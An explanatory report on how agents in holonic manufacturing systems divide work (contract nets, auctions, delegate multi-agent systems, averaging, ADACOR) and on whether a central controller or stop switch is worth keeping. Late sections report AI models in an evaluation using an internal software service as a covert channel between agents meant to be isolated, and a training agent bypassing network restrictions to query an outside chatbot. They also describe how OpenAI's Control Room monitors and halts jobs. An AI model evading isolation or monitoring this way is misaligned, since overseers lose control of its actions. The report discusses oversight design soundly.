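Even when every bid is accurate and every agent keeps its promises, the outcome can be poor. Take two jobs and two machines that can each do one job at a time:

| | Time on machine 1 | Time on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Job A | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Job B | 2 minutes | 9 minutes |

Job A chooses first and takes machine 1, where it will finish a minute sooner than on machine 2. Job B can then wait for machine 1 and finish at minute 4, or start at once on machine 2 and finish at minute 9. It waits, so all the work ends at minute 4. If A had taken machine 2, it would have finished one minute later, but B could have used machine 1 immediately and finished two minutes earlier. All the work would then have ended at minute 3.

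This is an example of myopia, which Cardin and colleagues attribute to agents' lack of information about their surroundings and the consequences of their actions. They distinguish social from temporal myopia. The myopia is social if B is already waiting and A ignores it. It is temporal if B arrives half a minute after A has started, because A could have avoided the problem only by forecasting B's arrival.

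A manager that handled both jobs together could compare the four possible assignments and pick the best. But ten jobs and five machines allow 5^10 assignments, nearly ten million, not counting the order of jobs on each machine. Efficient algorithms don't have to check them all, but they need information about all the jobs, and an agent that gathers it becomes a central scheduler. Cardin and colleagues accept some myopia as necessary because agents that consult less can react faster.

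### Prices and auctions

In the example, B gains more from machine 1 than A loses by giving it up, so there is room for a deal. An auction is one way to find it. Suppose each job loses €1 for every minute before it finishes, and machine 1 auctions its first slot:

1. The machine announces the slot to both jobs.
2. Each job works out what the slot is worth. A would finish at minute 2 with it and minute 3 without it, so A bids €1. B would finish at minute 2 with it and minute 4 without it, so B bids €2.
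3. B wins. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest losing bid, which here is €1.
4. A takes machine 2, and all the work ends at minute 3.

The procedure resembles a contract net, and many systems combine the two by using prices as bids, as TeleTruck's planning units do. In this auction, though, the jobs bid for the machine's time. Each bid expresses a job's needs as an amount of money, so the machine can compare jobs without any other information about them. The comparison assumes that bidders report their values honestly.

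The auction reduces total cost, which isn't always the same as finishing soonest. If A's delay costs €5 a minute, A bids €5 and wins the slot. The work then ends at minute 4 again, but the total delay cost is €14, compared with €17 if A had used machine 2. A factory that wanted to finish everything as early as possible would need to set different prices.

A more serious problem arises when one slot is useless without another. The gears need a hardening slot and then a tempering slot soon afterwards. If their order buys the first slot but loses the second to a higher bid, it has paid for a slot it can't use. The machines could let orders bid for packages of slots, but 10 slots can form 1,023 different packages, and 20 slots can form more than a million.

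Monostori and colleagues report an objection by the agent researcher H. Van Dyke Parunak that a price reduces a complicated situation to one number, attached to one fully specified choice. It can't express a set of commitments that depend on what happens later. On this view, markets have worked mainly where the system returns to the same state after each transaction. A crane that always ends a lift empty and in the same place can sell each lift separately. A furnace is harder to handle this way, because the batch it accepts now determines which baskets can join that batch and when the furnace will be free again.

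### Leaving information for others

Contract nets and auctions require agents to contact each other directly, but ants coordinate indirectly, which biologists call stigmergy. An ant that finds food lays a trail of scent, or pheromone, on its way home, which gives ants at the nest a clue to food far away. Other ants follow the trail and strengthen it, and when the food runs out, the trail evaporates.

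Software can imitate the trail by storing a number for each link between two places. Holvoet, Weyns and Valckenaers, in *Patterns of Delegate MAS*, give a typical rule for updating it:

new value = (1 − ρ) × old value + fresh deposit

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the trail fades. With ρ = 0.1, a deposit of 10 per round holds a trail at 100. If the deposits stop, the trail falls below half its strength after seven rounds. With ρ = 0.5 it would halve every round, so the trail along a blocked route would fade sooner, but so would the trail along a good route if a few deposits failed to arrive.

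Valckenaers and Van Brussel (2005) added coordination of this general kind to PROSA. In a delegate multi-agent system, as the method is now known, a holon delegates part of its work to a swarm of small, mobile programs. They travel through a software map of the factory, not through the factory itself, and each does one of three jobs:

- **Feasibility messages** start from the resource holons. They leave signposts around the map to show which operations lie in which direction.
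- **Exploring messages** start from the order holons. Each one tries out a possible route, and at every machine it asks when the job would finish if it arrived at a given time.
- **Intention messages** also start from the order holons. Once an order has chosen a route, they travel along it and book the machines.

Suppose the basket of gears is ready at 9:00. Hardening takes two hours, tempering takes one, and the plant's layout ties each hardening furnace to its own tempering furnace. Furnace 1 is idle, but its tempering furnace is busy until 13:00. Furnace 2 is busy until 9:30, but its tempering furnace is free. A contract net for the hardening alone would assign the gears to furnace 1, which would finish at 11:00 instead of 11:30. The exploring messages follow both routes to the end and return finish times of 14:00 for the route through furnace 1 and 12:30 for the route through furnace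 2. The order holon chooses the second route and sends intention messages to book furnace 2 from 9:30 and its tempering furnace from 11:30.

Each booking expires unless the order renews it. The order also keeps exploring in case something changes. If furnace 2 breaks down at 9:20, the order learns of the delay from its next exploring messages and can move to another route. It doesn't need to cancel its old bookings, since it can let them expire. The bookings also improve everyone's forecasts, because each furnace can see its future workload and take it into account when the next exploring message arrives. Van Brussel and Valckenaers point out that these forecasts together amount to a schedule, although no single agent has drawn it up.

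The designer has to choose how long a booking lasts. If it lasts five minutes and the order fails just after renewing it, the furnace keeps a slot for a job that may never come. If it lasts only a few seconds, a brief network fault can wipe out the bookings of orders that are still on their way. Orders that switch routes too readily also cause trouble, because every change alters the forecasts other orders rely on and can set off oscillation. Holvoet and colleagues therefore recommend some inertia, such as making an order keep its chosen route for a while.

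The Leuven researchers called these messages "ants", but Holvoet and colleagues later concluded that the method isn't true ant-colony optimisation, and they prefer the name "smart messages". In ant-colony optimisation, agents leave scores for the quality of routes, and later agents choose routes at random, favouring those with better scores. A delegate multi-agent system instead leaves dated facts and bookings, and the order compares complete routes.

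The method that Van Brussel and Valckenaers present as a remedy for myopia helps with temporal myopia, but not necessarily with social myopia. In the gears example, it lets an order see queues that it would otherwise discover only on arrival. In the two-job example, however, A could have a perfect forecast of B's delay and still book machine 1, because A would finish sooner there. For A to move, machine 1 would have to give B priority, or A would have to count B's delay against its own plan. A staff holon could recommend machine 2, but A's own finishing time would be a third shorter on machine 1, and A might well treat that as a significantly better plan.

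In one of Van Brussel and Valckenaers' experiments, two robotic wheelchairs had to pass in opposite directions through a corridor wide enough for one. When they relied only on obstacle avoidance, both could enter almost together and get stuck manoeuvring around each other. The researchers then gave the corridor its own resource holon with a diary for bookings. Each wheelchair entered only with a valid booking, while the other waited outside. The test was small, but it shows that a resource holon can represent anything scarce, including floor space.

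Monostori and colleagues describe an industrial prototype at a company that makes products by 3D printing. The researchers added forecasts based on delegate multi-agent systems to the company's own production software. Each machine builds several products at once, and working out how to pack them together takes a lot of computing and often human help. The forecasts are refreshed too often for that, so the team used quick approximations of the packing. The prototype produced short-term forecasts, which could, for example, help surgeons plan operations that need custom-made fixtures. This was a test of forecasting and doesn't show that the method divides work better than another scheduler would.

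The method also needs steady communication, even when nothing in the factory changes. If 100 orders each send five exploring messages a minute along routes with ten stops, the machines have to answer 5,000 queries a minute.

### Averaging with neighbours

Sometimes the agents don't need to assign particular jobs yet. They only need to agree on a number, such as a fair workload, a common speed or a meeting time. In average consensus, each agent starts with its own number and repeatedly moves it towards those of its neighbours:

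x_i(t + 1) = x_i(t) + ε × Σ (x_j(t) − x_i(t))

Here x_i(t) is agent i's number in round t, the sum covers all its neighbours j, and ε is the step size. All agents update at the same time.

Suppose three machines in a line have 0, 3 and 9 hours of work waiting, and ε = 1/3. The first machine moves up by a third of its difference from the middle one, from 0 to 1. The last machine moves down by a third of its difference from the middle one, from 9 to 7. The middle machine gains 2 and loses 1, so it goes from 3 to 4. The next round gives 2, 4 and 6, and by the tenth round all three are within 0.1 of 4.

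The rule can also describe moving the work itself. In the first round, the third machine passes two hours of work to the second, and the second passes one hour to the first. Transfers don't add or remove work, so the total stays at 12 hours and the mean at 4.

On a fixed, connected, undirected graph, the numbers always converge to the mean of the starting values if ε is greater than 0 and less than 1/d, where d is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has. Each condition has a purpose:

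- *Fixed* means that the links don't change from round to round, which keeps the analysis simple. Convergence is also possible on some changing networks.
- *Connected* means that there is a path between any two agents. Otherwise each separate part of the network settles on its own mean.
- *Undirected* means that influence runs equally in both directions along each link, so that the changes cancel and the total stays the same.
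- The limit on ε makes each new value a weighted average of the agent's old value and its neighbours' values, with a positive weight on each. The highest value therefore can't rise, and the lowest can't fall.

In the line of three, the middle machine has two neighbours, so any ε below 1/2 is safe. This is stricter than the exact limit, 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that records the links. For this line λ is 3, so any ε below 2/3 works. With ε = 1, the values would go from 0, 3, 9 to 3, 6, 3, then 6, 0, 6, then 0, 12, 0, swinging more and more widely around an unchanged mean of 4.

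Monostori and colleagues cite a theorem by Reza Olfati-Saber and Richard Murray that guarantees exponentially fast convergence under certain conditions on the network. The theorem also covers some networks with one-way links. "Exponentially fast" means that the disagreement shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round, but that proportion can be tiny. With ε = 1/3, the slowest-fading differences halve in less than two rounds in the line of three, but take about 190 rounds to halve in a line of 30.

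Averaging is often inefficient in a small group. The line of three machines uses four messages a round, or 40 in ten rounds. If the middle machine acted as head, it could collect two reports, calculate the exact mean and send two replies, using four messages in all. Averaging makes more sense when no agent can reach all the others or the group can't depend on a head. Monostori and colleagues list flocks of vehicles that have to align their speed and direction, formations of unmanned aircraft and clusters of satellites.

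Losing an agent can leave the others with a misleading answer. If the third machine fails after the first round, the remaining two hold 1 and 4 and converge on 2.5. The original mean was 4, and the mean of the survivors' own starting values was 1.5. Even a correct mean specifies only how much work each machine should have. The machines still need a contract net or something similar to decide which jobs to move, and a five-hour job may not split into the amounts needed.

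### Choosing among them

The table compares the four methods for a group of n machines.

| Method | Messages needed | Information shared | Speed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract net | Up to 2n + 1 for each job | A summary of the job, and the bids | One exchange, limited by the deadline | An early job takes a machine that a later job needs more |
| Auction | Similar for a single slot; many more if bidders want packages | Mainly prices | One exchange with sealed bids, longer with repeated bidding | A bidder wins one slot but not the other it needs |
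| Delegate multi-agent system | A constant stream, even when nothing changes | Bookings and forecasts, stored at each machine | Forecasts are ready early, but news takes time to spread | An order acts on an outdated forecast |
| Averaging | Two per link in each round | One number, with neighbours only | A few rounds in a small group, hundreds in a long chain | The group settles on a wrong mean after losing an agent |

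A factory can combine these methods. The machines could use averaging to find out which have too much work, then invite bids for the surplus jobs, with each bidder using exploring messages to forecast its finishing time. A contract net is probably the natural place to start when jobs are short and separate, because there is little to forecast. A factory gains more from booking ahead as the sequence of steps gets longer.

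### The same protocols at every level

A superholon can also use all these methods, because its head can send and receive the same messages as a single agent. Van Brussel and Valckenaers extended their heat-treatment case to a network of factories with no overall command centre, where companies could join or leave. Each factory appeared in the network as a single resource holon that offered all the services of its furnaces and other equipment. An order holon first searched for a factory and transport, and then for a route through the equipment inside that factory.

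With a contract net, the process could work like this:

1. The order announces the job to the factories.
2. Each factory's head announces it to its own furnaces, with an earlier deadline.
3. The furnaces bid, and each head uses the best inner bid to prepare the factory's bid.
4. The order chooses a factory, and that factory's head awards the job to the furnace.

The factory doesn't have to show its schedule to customers or rival firms. This matters in a network of separate companies, where Van Brussel and Valckenaers say coordination has to work without disclosing sensitive information.

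Nesting doesn't necessarily reduce the number of messages. With five factories of ten furnaces each, a contract net that contacted every furnace directly would need up to 101 messages. The nested version needs up to 112 because the factory heads add their own. Its advantage is that no agent has to compare more than ten bids, whereas the order agent in the flat version may have to compare 50. The heads could cut the total to 12 messages by bidding from their own records, but an out-of-date record could then lead a factory to promise a furnace that is no longer free.

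Time also passes between a furnace's bid and the final award. If the factory keeps the slot open, it may turn away other work for a job it never gets. If it sells the slot in the meantime, it may have to break its promise. More levels make the delay longer, because each level has to collect its bids before the one above can decide.

Delegate multi-agent systems can be nested similarly. A factory is a single stop for an exploring message from the network, and the factory's holon returns a forecast that it gets by sending its own exploring messages. The levels can be temporary. Cardin and colleagues describe H²CM, an architecture based on PROSA, in which a large resource can contain whole holarchies with their own resource, order and product holons. The system can create and dissolve these holarchies while it is running.

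Averaging needs a small change because groups differ in size. Suppose a group of two machines has a mean workload of 1 hour and a group of eight has a mean of 6 hours. Averaging these means gives 3.5 hours, but the mean for all ten machines is 5. The groups' heads should instead average the total hours (2 and 48) and the numbers of machines (2 and 8) separately. This gives 25 hours and 5 machines, and dividing the first by the second gives the correct mean of 5 hours.

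## How much central control remains in practice?

Agents can divide work among themselves by bidding or booking ahead, but several well-known holonic designs keep a central planner, and much of the engineering goes into deciding when the agents may ignore it. One example is ADACOR, a Portuguese architecture for factory control. Cardin and colleagues class it as decentralised, although in normal operation it looks more like a hierarchy. They add that it uses centralisation to optimise the factory as a whole.

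### A machine failure in ADACOR

*ADACOR* (Leitão and Restivo, 2006) uses product, task and operational holons, which closely match PROSA's product, order and resource holons. It adds supervisor holons, which do more than PROSA's staff holon. Besides planning for a group of other holons, a supervisor forms the group and offers its combined skills to the rest of the factory.

The example plant has two cells, one with three machines and the other with two. Each cell has a supervisor, and a third supervisor covers the whole plant. Suppose a drill in the three-machine cell breaks down.

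1. Until then, the supervisors regularly draw up schedules and propose them to the task and operational holons. Each operational holon has an autonomy factor, a number that sets how independently it acts. While the number is low, the holon follows the proposals. It may still refuse one, and the supervisor then has to reschedule.
2. The drill's holon diagnoses the fault and tries to recover. If it can't, it raises its own autonomy factor and estimates how long recovery will take, using the type of fault and past cases.
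3. It leaves a software "pheromone" with the neighbouring supervisors, in proportion to the estimate. The holons below them detect this signal and pass it on. It gets weaker with each level of supervisors it crosses.
4. Holons that detect the signal raise their autonomy factors too. The task holons now auction their operations directly to the machines. The supervisors can go on proposing schedules, but the machines will probably reject them.
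5. When the estimated time is up, the holons check the signal. If it is still there, they carry on negotiating for another period of the same length. Once the drill recovers, its holon stops renewing the signal, the others lower their autonomy factors, and the supervisor reschedules around whatever they have arranged in the meantime.

The strength of the signal determines how much of the plant leaves central control. Leitão and Restivo give no rate at which it weakens, so this example assumes that it halves at each level and that machines respond to anything above 8. A forecast of 20 minutes produces a signal of 20 in the drill's own cell, 10 at the plant supervisor and 5 in the other cell. The drill's neighbours start negotiating, and the other cell keeps to its schedule. A forecast of 40 minutes produces a signal of 10 in the other cell, and every machine drops the plan. The drill's holon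 makes the forecast, so one pessimistic estimate from it can suspend central planning across the plant.

In principle the autonomy factor can take many values, so that a distant machine becomes only slightly more independent. Leitão and Restivo expected this to make the change more gradual but decisions more complex and slower. Their prototype used only two values, so each machine either followed its supervisor or didn't. Ten years later, in *Dynamic Switching Mechanism to Support Self-organization in ADACOR Holonic Control System*, Barbosa and Leitão (2016) still described a balance between two states, which they tested on a small production system.

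The amount of central control depends on how often things go wrong. If an eight-hour shift has one 20-minute disturbance, the hierarchy is in charge 96% of the time. If it has six that don't overlap, that falls to 75%.

The signal also has to travel through the supervisors. A machine can ignore its supervisor's schedule, but it relies on that supervisor to alert the other machines when something is wrong. Leitão and Restivo examine the easier case, the loss of a machine. Losing a supervisor might leave a cell without a new plan or a signal to start negotiating.

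### ADACOR2

In *Structural Self-organized Holonic Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems*, Barbosa, Leitão and colleagues objected that ADACOR could only move between two arrangements fixed in advance. They proposed a successor, ADACOR2, which lets the holons look for other arrangements.

Holons respond to small disturbances through behavioural self-organisation, in which a holon picks a different behaviour from a set it already has. They respond to larger ones through structural self-organisation, which changes the relations between holons. A machine can move to another group, belong to several groups or work on its own. If the factory's equipment is movable, the machine can also change its place on the floor. A separate component limits how readily the holons reorganise.

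When a supervisor loses the only machine in its group that can do a certain operation, it searches the factory for another. If it finds one in another group, it negotiates with that group's supervisor. If they agree and the machine's holon accepts, the machine then belongs to both groups, and the two supervisors negotiate over its time. A machine with no supervisor can negotiate for itself.

Barbosa and colleagues borrowed the simple rules that keep shoals of fish and flocks of birds together without a leader. But they kept a central authority, a supervisor in each group, because they wanted the optimisation that supervisors provide.

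Even the part of their test that ran without a supervisor was less decentralised than it sounds. It simulated six machines that could change places. When a batch of orders arrived, the machines exchanged their queues, jobs, processing times and positions. Each machine's holon worked out a new layout, and all of them adopted the best one. No single agent was in charge, but each did the work of a central planner, using the same information a central planner would have. This is easy with six machines but would be much harder with several hundred.

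### Switching between structures

ADACOR's holons loosen the hierarchy themselves. In a design for fleets of unmanned vehicles, by Sadik, Bolder and Subasic (2023), in *A self-adaptive system of systems architecture to enable its ad-hoc scalability*, a mission control centre chooses the structure while the fleet is running, or a human operator chooses it through the centre. There are three patterns:

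- In the central pattern, the centre commands every vehicle directly. Vehicles can't contact each other except through the centre.
- In the hierarchical pattern, the centre commands leader vehicles, and each leader commands its followers.
- In the holonic pattern, there is a further layer, and some vehicles also communicate as equals. If a vehicle that is carrying out a plan fails, the layer above can promote another to replace it.

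Sadik and colleagues ran a 20-minute simulation with up to five aircraft and three ground vehicles. The centre could handle three direct links and each leader could handle two, so the central pattern had room for three vehicles and the hierarchical pattern for nine. The ground vehicles were out of the centre's range and needed an aircraft to relay their messages. When the operator ordered a switch to the central pattern partway through, the centre lost control of the two ground vehicles it had been reaching through aircraft.

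Whenever the centre made the choice and the fleet was connected, it chose the hierarchical pattern. The holonic pattern appeared only in the last test, because the operator ordered it. Traffic at the centre then rose from 6,400 to 16,000 kilobits with the same eight vehicles, even though the holonic pattern is supposed to depend less on the centre. The extra layers and the messages between peers explain the increase.

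In the holonic pattern that Sadik and colleagues describe, the centre still commands the top layer of vehicles and decides which pattern the vehicles use, and nothing in the design takes over if it fails. Their claim that the pattern has practically no single point of failure is therefore true only of the vehicles, which can replace each other. Sadik and colleagues also want to keep the human operator, because the centre's rules don't cover surprises such as a cyberattack.

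### Centres that are easy to miss

Even if no agent gives orders, all the agents may depend on something that one organisation runs or one person can change. The table lists common examples.

| What the agents share | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A directory | Leitão and Restivo and Sadik and colleagues both used JADE, a software platform with central lists of agents and their services | Agents can't find newcomers or replacements |
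| A vocabulary or standard | ADACOR's holons must agree on one before they can exchange information | A new version can cut off agents that still use the old one |
| An identity service | Ashfaq and colleagues have holons get certificates from a trusted body, such as a cloud service | The service can go down or refuse to admit an agent |
| Software or an AI model | Vehicles from several firms might use the same route planner | One bad update affects every vehicle |
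| Rules for joining and voting | In Ashfaq and colleagues' model, developers write them | Whoever edits the rules can change who has power |

The loss of a directory may go unnoticed for a while, because agents that already have each other's addresses can keep working. Problems start when an agent needs to find a replacement for one of the others, which is likely to happen during some other failure.

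Ashfaq and colleagues' identity service matters most when a group forms. Each holon first needs a stable connection to the trusted body to get certificates and keys. To form a group, a holon sends the body a list of possible partners. The body checks that they agree and gives them a shared secret, after which the group can run without the body. Their example is disaster response, where a rescue team may have a poor connection to its command centre. A team that formed before it set out can carry on, but an ambulance that arrives without certificates may have to wait for a connection.

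The voting rules are just as important. In a group of ten, a 60% threshold requires six votes. If a developer raises it to 90%, any two members can block a decision. This changes what the group can do, even though the members still vote and no agent is in charge. Ashfaq and colleagues also give each collaboration a mediator, a holon that assembles the others for a task and runs the schedule. The developer decides how to choose the mediator, for example by battery life or computing power.

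Shared services can also connect agents that a designer meant to keep apart. This happened in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI's models wrote files to an internal service for fetching software components, using it as a message board between agents that should have been isolated, and also reached the internet through it. A diagram of who commands whom would probably not have shown that service.

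### Who can stop the whole system?

A system without a central planner may still need someone who can stop it. Suppose several haulage firms share a route planner that starts sending trucks onto a closed bridge. The type of system of systems determines who can halt the trucks.

In a directed system, the central manager can order every truck to stop. In an acknowledged system, the manager can withhold money or press the firms to act, and may have to persuade them one at a time. In a collaborative system, the members can stop dealing with a firm that won't cooperate, which protects them but doesn't stop the firm's trucks. In a virtual system, each owner can stop only its own trucks, and only someone outside the system, perhaps the police, can do more.

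*LLM-Ehnanced Holonic Architecture for Ad-Hoc Scalable SoS* (2025) rates central management across the types as "yes", "semi", "no" and "no". These ratings are accurate for management, but the two types rated "no" still differ, because only the collaborative type can at least exclude a member.

Practitioners have long complained about this lack of authority. The systems engineer Judith Dahmann's 2014 summary of a survey by the International Council on Systems Engineering listed seven areas of difficulty, including authority over the whole. Leadership was another, because the person responsible for the whole often can't give orders to the people who run the parts. The others included the constituent systems' differing perspectives and testing the whole when each part changes on its own timetable.

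Correcting a system requires more information than halting it. Anyone who can reach the trucks can stop them, but to correct their routes, someone has to know where each one should go instead, which requires much of the information that decentralised designs leave with the agents.

### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI took the opposite approach to halting. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop any of them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out OpenAI's wider plan for containing and monitoring its models. The company's research includes very large groups of agents, one with 10,000 members, but they all run on infrastructure OpenAI controls.

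A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how a halt works:

1. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model doing the job. If they find a problem, they can raise an alert or stop the job, depending on the risk.
2. To stop it, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

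A halt takes up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores and reuses recent permission checks. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay. As 日本時事新聞 points out, the block operates at a lower level than the researchers' own programs, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function. 凤凰网 adds that the system covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models and that the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services have separate arrangements.

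Control Room differs most strikingly from a holonic design when it fails. The holons below a failed supervisor should carry on as best they can, but if Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, every job it covers loses permission to use the model. OpenAI chose to lose work in that situation rather than let models run unsupervised.

The 35 seconds also cover only the last step. On 20 September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, a training agent got past the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later, but that the job stopped only after two and a half hours. A faster switch would have saved little of that time unless someone had also decided sooner to use it, and a halt cannot take back a message that an agent has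 already sent.

Control Room has its own overseers. An internal safety group may review decisions about the models, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises them. This works because everyone involved answers to one organisation, whereas a shipping line is unlikely to let a port operator use a server to decide every 35 seconds whether the line's vehicles may move.

The underlying method could still be useful to a fleet with one owner. If each vehicle needs a permission that expires, it stops when the permission isn't renewed. If 1,000 vehicles in a holarchy instead depend on a stop order passed down through the heads, some may never receive it. With three hops that each succeed 99% of the time, about 30 vehicles on average miss the order and keep driving. Expiring permissions work like the expiring bookings in a delegate multi-agent system and share their drawback, which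 is that a brief network fault can stop vehicles if the expiry time is short. Renewals also create traffic. Renewing 1,000 permissions every 35 seconds takes about 29 renewals a second, and renewing them every second takes 1,000.

### Is a centre worth keeping?

The usual argument for a central controller is that it makes better plans, and ADACOR's designers accepted this for normal operation. A central controller can also settle disputes between agents of equal rank and give outsiders someone to hold responsible. For agents that might do serious harm, the strongest reason to have one is probably that it can stop them all, even if it plans poorly.

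Against this, a centre can become overloaded, and its mistakes affect the whole system. It is also an attractive target, particularly if it can stop everything. Suppose it is unavailable for 0.1% of the year, or nearly nine hours. With a default like Control Room's, the whole system stops for that time, whereas with the holonic default it keeps running and nobody can halt it. Stopping for nine hours is tolerable for AI research but would be disastrous for a power grid. Where the parts have different owners, a centre with real power may not be possible, because the owners won't agree to it.

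These arguments apply to different powers, and a designer can put those powers in different places. A port could let its quay fleets assign their own jobs, keep a central stop for its own vehicles, and rely on the gate to keep out a shipping line's vehicle that misbehaves. It would also have to decide what "stop" means for each machine. A parked truck can stay where it is, but a crane with a container in the air has to put it down first.

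## Do holonic factories work better than centrally controlled ones?

In published comparisons, holonic control does about as well as hierarchical control when nothing goes wrong, and somewhat better when machines break down. The holonic designs that perform this well keep a central planner. Control with no level above the machines is usually the slowest, though breakdowns slow it relatively little. Most of these results come from small plants or simulations, and the people who designed the systems ran the tests.

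### ADACOR with and without breakdowns

*Implementation and Validation of a Holonic Manufacturing Control System* (Leitão and Restivo, 2005) compared three kinds of control on a partly simulated plant in Porto. The real part had turning, milling and drilling machines, robots, an automated storage system and one driverless vehicle. Two simulated cells added alternative machines for the orders. The plant made parts for an ashtray and a box, in batches of six orders. The largest test had four batches, with 24 orders and 68 operations in total.

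All three kinds of control ran on the same ADACOR software. In the hierarchical version, the machines always followed a supervisor's schedule, while the heterarchical version had no supervisor and the full ADACOR version could switch between the two. Nothing failed in half the scenarios. In the other half, one turning machine failed with a probability of 25%, and each failure destroyed the part and stopped the machine for 60 seconds.

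The main measure was lead time, the time a part takes to get through the plant, including waiting and transport. Leitão and Restivo fitted a straight line to the results for each kind of control. The table shows the lead times from those lines, apparently in seconds, for the smallest and largest loads.

| Control | 6 orders, no breakdowns | 24 orders, no breakdowns | 6 orders, breakdowns | 24 orders, breakdowns |
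|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 222 | 392 | 252 | 404 |
| Heterarchical | 239 | 477 | 258 | 486 |
| ADACOR | 222 | 392 | 244 | 369 |

Without breakdowns, ADACOR operates as a hierarchical system, so its results match the hierarchical ones by design. Heterarchical lead times were 8% longer than hierarchical ones with six orders and 22% longer with 24. Leitão and Restivo attribute the difference to the hierarchical supervisor's better plans. Planning orders together helps more when more of them compete for the same machines.

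With breakdowns, ADACOR had the shortest lead times, about 9% shorter than under hierarchical control at the heaviest load. Leitão and Restivo measured agility by how much breakdowns reduced throughput, the number of parts finished in a given time. With 18 orders, throughput fell by 9.5% under hierarchical control, 7.0% under heterarchical control and 5.6% under ADACOR. A small loss doesn't mean good performance, since heterarchical control lost less than hierarchical control but still had longer lead times because it was slower even without breakdowns.

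Oddly, the table shows a shorter lead time for ADACOR with breakdowns than without them at 24 orders, although Leitão and Restivo conclude that every kind of control does worse when machines fail. Perhaps the destroyed parts left more room for the others, or a straight line fits the data poorly. Either way, ADACOR's advantage over hierarchical control at heavy loads is less certain than the table suggests.

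Every stoppage also lasted exactly 60 seconds, which suits ADACOR because it relies on forecasts of recovery time. Leitão and Restivo called the results preliminary because the prototype was immature and they had run few experiments.

The researchers could also add, remove or change a machine without reprogramming or restarting the rest of the system, a practical benefit that lead times don't measure. Leitão and Restivo (2008) later concluded in *Implementation of a holonic control system in a flexible manufacturing system* that their experiments confirmed the merits of the design.

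### The Valenciennes test cell

Results from different plants are hard to compare, so *Benchmarking flexible job-shop scheduling and control systems* (Trentesaux, Pach and colleagues, 2013) proposed a shared test based on AIP-PRIMECA, a real assembly cell at the University of Valenciennes. Shuttles carry plates around a one-way monorail to machines that mount components on the plates and inspect the result. Each type of plate is named after a letter, and customers order words. In the example tests, the order was one BELT and one AIP, so the cell had to finish seven plates using four shuttles.

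The researchers first calculated the best possible plan, which finished the last plate after 395 seconds. The calculation took more than an hour, although the plan covered less than seven minutes of production.

They then tried a decentralised method called potential fields. Each machine sends out a signal for every operation it offers, which weakens with distance and when the machine is busy. At each junction, a shuttle heads for the strongest signal for the operation it needs next. If two machines offer that operation and the nearer one has a queue, the shuttle may go to the farther one. No single program stores or processes all the information. The table shows when the last plate was finished, in seconds.

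| Case | Calculated or simulated | Real cell |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible plan | 395 | Not run |
| Potential fields, no disturbance | 448 | 528 |
| Potential fields, one assembly machine out for 175 seconds | 491 | 589 |
| Potential fields, half of inspected plates need repair | 549 | Not run |
| Potential fields, part of the track closed for 175 seconds | Not run | 548 |

In simulation, potential fields took 53 seconds (13%) longer than the best plan. The difference disappeared when Trentesaux and colleagues launched the plates in the same order as the best plan, so all of the delay came from the launch order and none from the shuttles' own choices of machine. This is a rare measurement of myopia, and it suggests a simple remedy in which a planner sets the launch order and the shuttles decide everything else. However, the test covered only one set of seven plates, and the shuttles' choices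 might add time in a busier cell.

The real cell took another 80 seconds because messages took time, shuttle speeds varied, and for safety each machine waited for the departing shuttle to reach the next junction before starting on another plate. Comparing the real cell's 528 seconds with the best plan's calculated 395 would be unfair, because that plan would have faced the same delays.

When an assembly machine broke down, a shuttle waiting there left for another machine, and shuttles returned to the first machine when it recovered. The 175-second breakdown delayed the last plate by 43 seconds in simulation and 61 seconds on the real cell. When the researchers closed a section of track, two shuttles took a longer route and the last plate was 20 seconds late.

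These are good results, but no other controller was tested under the same disturbances. The exact calculation was far too slow to make a new plan during production. Trentesaux and colleagues point to faster methods that look for a good plan instead of the best one. A fair test would compare potential fields with a central controller that found such a plan within a few seconds.

### ADACOR2 on the same cell

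Barbosa, Leitão and colleagues (2015) made a more direct comparison in *Behavioural validation of the ADACOR2 Self-organized Holonic Multi-Agent Manufacturing System*. They simulated the Valenciennes cell under hierarchical control, heterarchical control, ADACOR and ADACOR2. In this test, ADACOR2's holons could switch between a contract net and potential fields. They ran each design 30 times on each of five sets of orders without disturbances, and another 30 times on each set with a machine that stopped for 60 seconds after every fourth job.

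Without breakdowns, the three designs with a supervisor finished soonest. Heterarchical control was slowest, which Barbosa and colleagues attributed to myopia. With breakdowns, ADACOR2 was fastest. Breakdowns added the least time under heterarchical control and the most under hierarchical control, as most people would expect.

ADACOR2 saved less time as the work increased, an average of 91 seconds on a set of seven plates but only 15 seconds on a set of 29. Barbosa and colleagues don't state which of the other designs they measured these savings against. They suggest that the savings fell because they had not adjusted ADACOR2's settings for each set of orders, and because a congested cell leaves less freedom to reorganise. In Porto, however, ADACOR's lead over hierarchical control had grown with the load, so it is unclear from the two studies what would happen in a factory with hundreds of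 orders.

Barbosa and colleagues say hierarchical control responds poorly to breakdowns because the top level needs time to recompute an optimal plan. If they are right, faster computers or a planner that accepts a slightly worse plan should remove part of the disadvantage. The breakdowns were also regular, so a planner that detected the pattern could have scheduled around them, as it would for maintenance.

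For the separate test of movable machines, Barbosa and colleagues used an imaginary version of the cell with driverless vehicles instead of the monorail. An order for two BELTs was already under way when an order for five AIPs arrived. Moving the machines cut the total time from 1,147.5 to 1,112 seconds, or 3%, and the average time per order by 11%. Transport's share of the time fell from 19.4% to 14.9%.

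The baseline was the same system with its machines kept in place, so the comparison measures the benefit of moving them. A central planner could also have moved them.

### What these tests leave out

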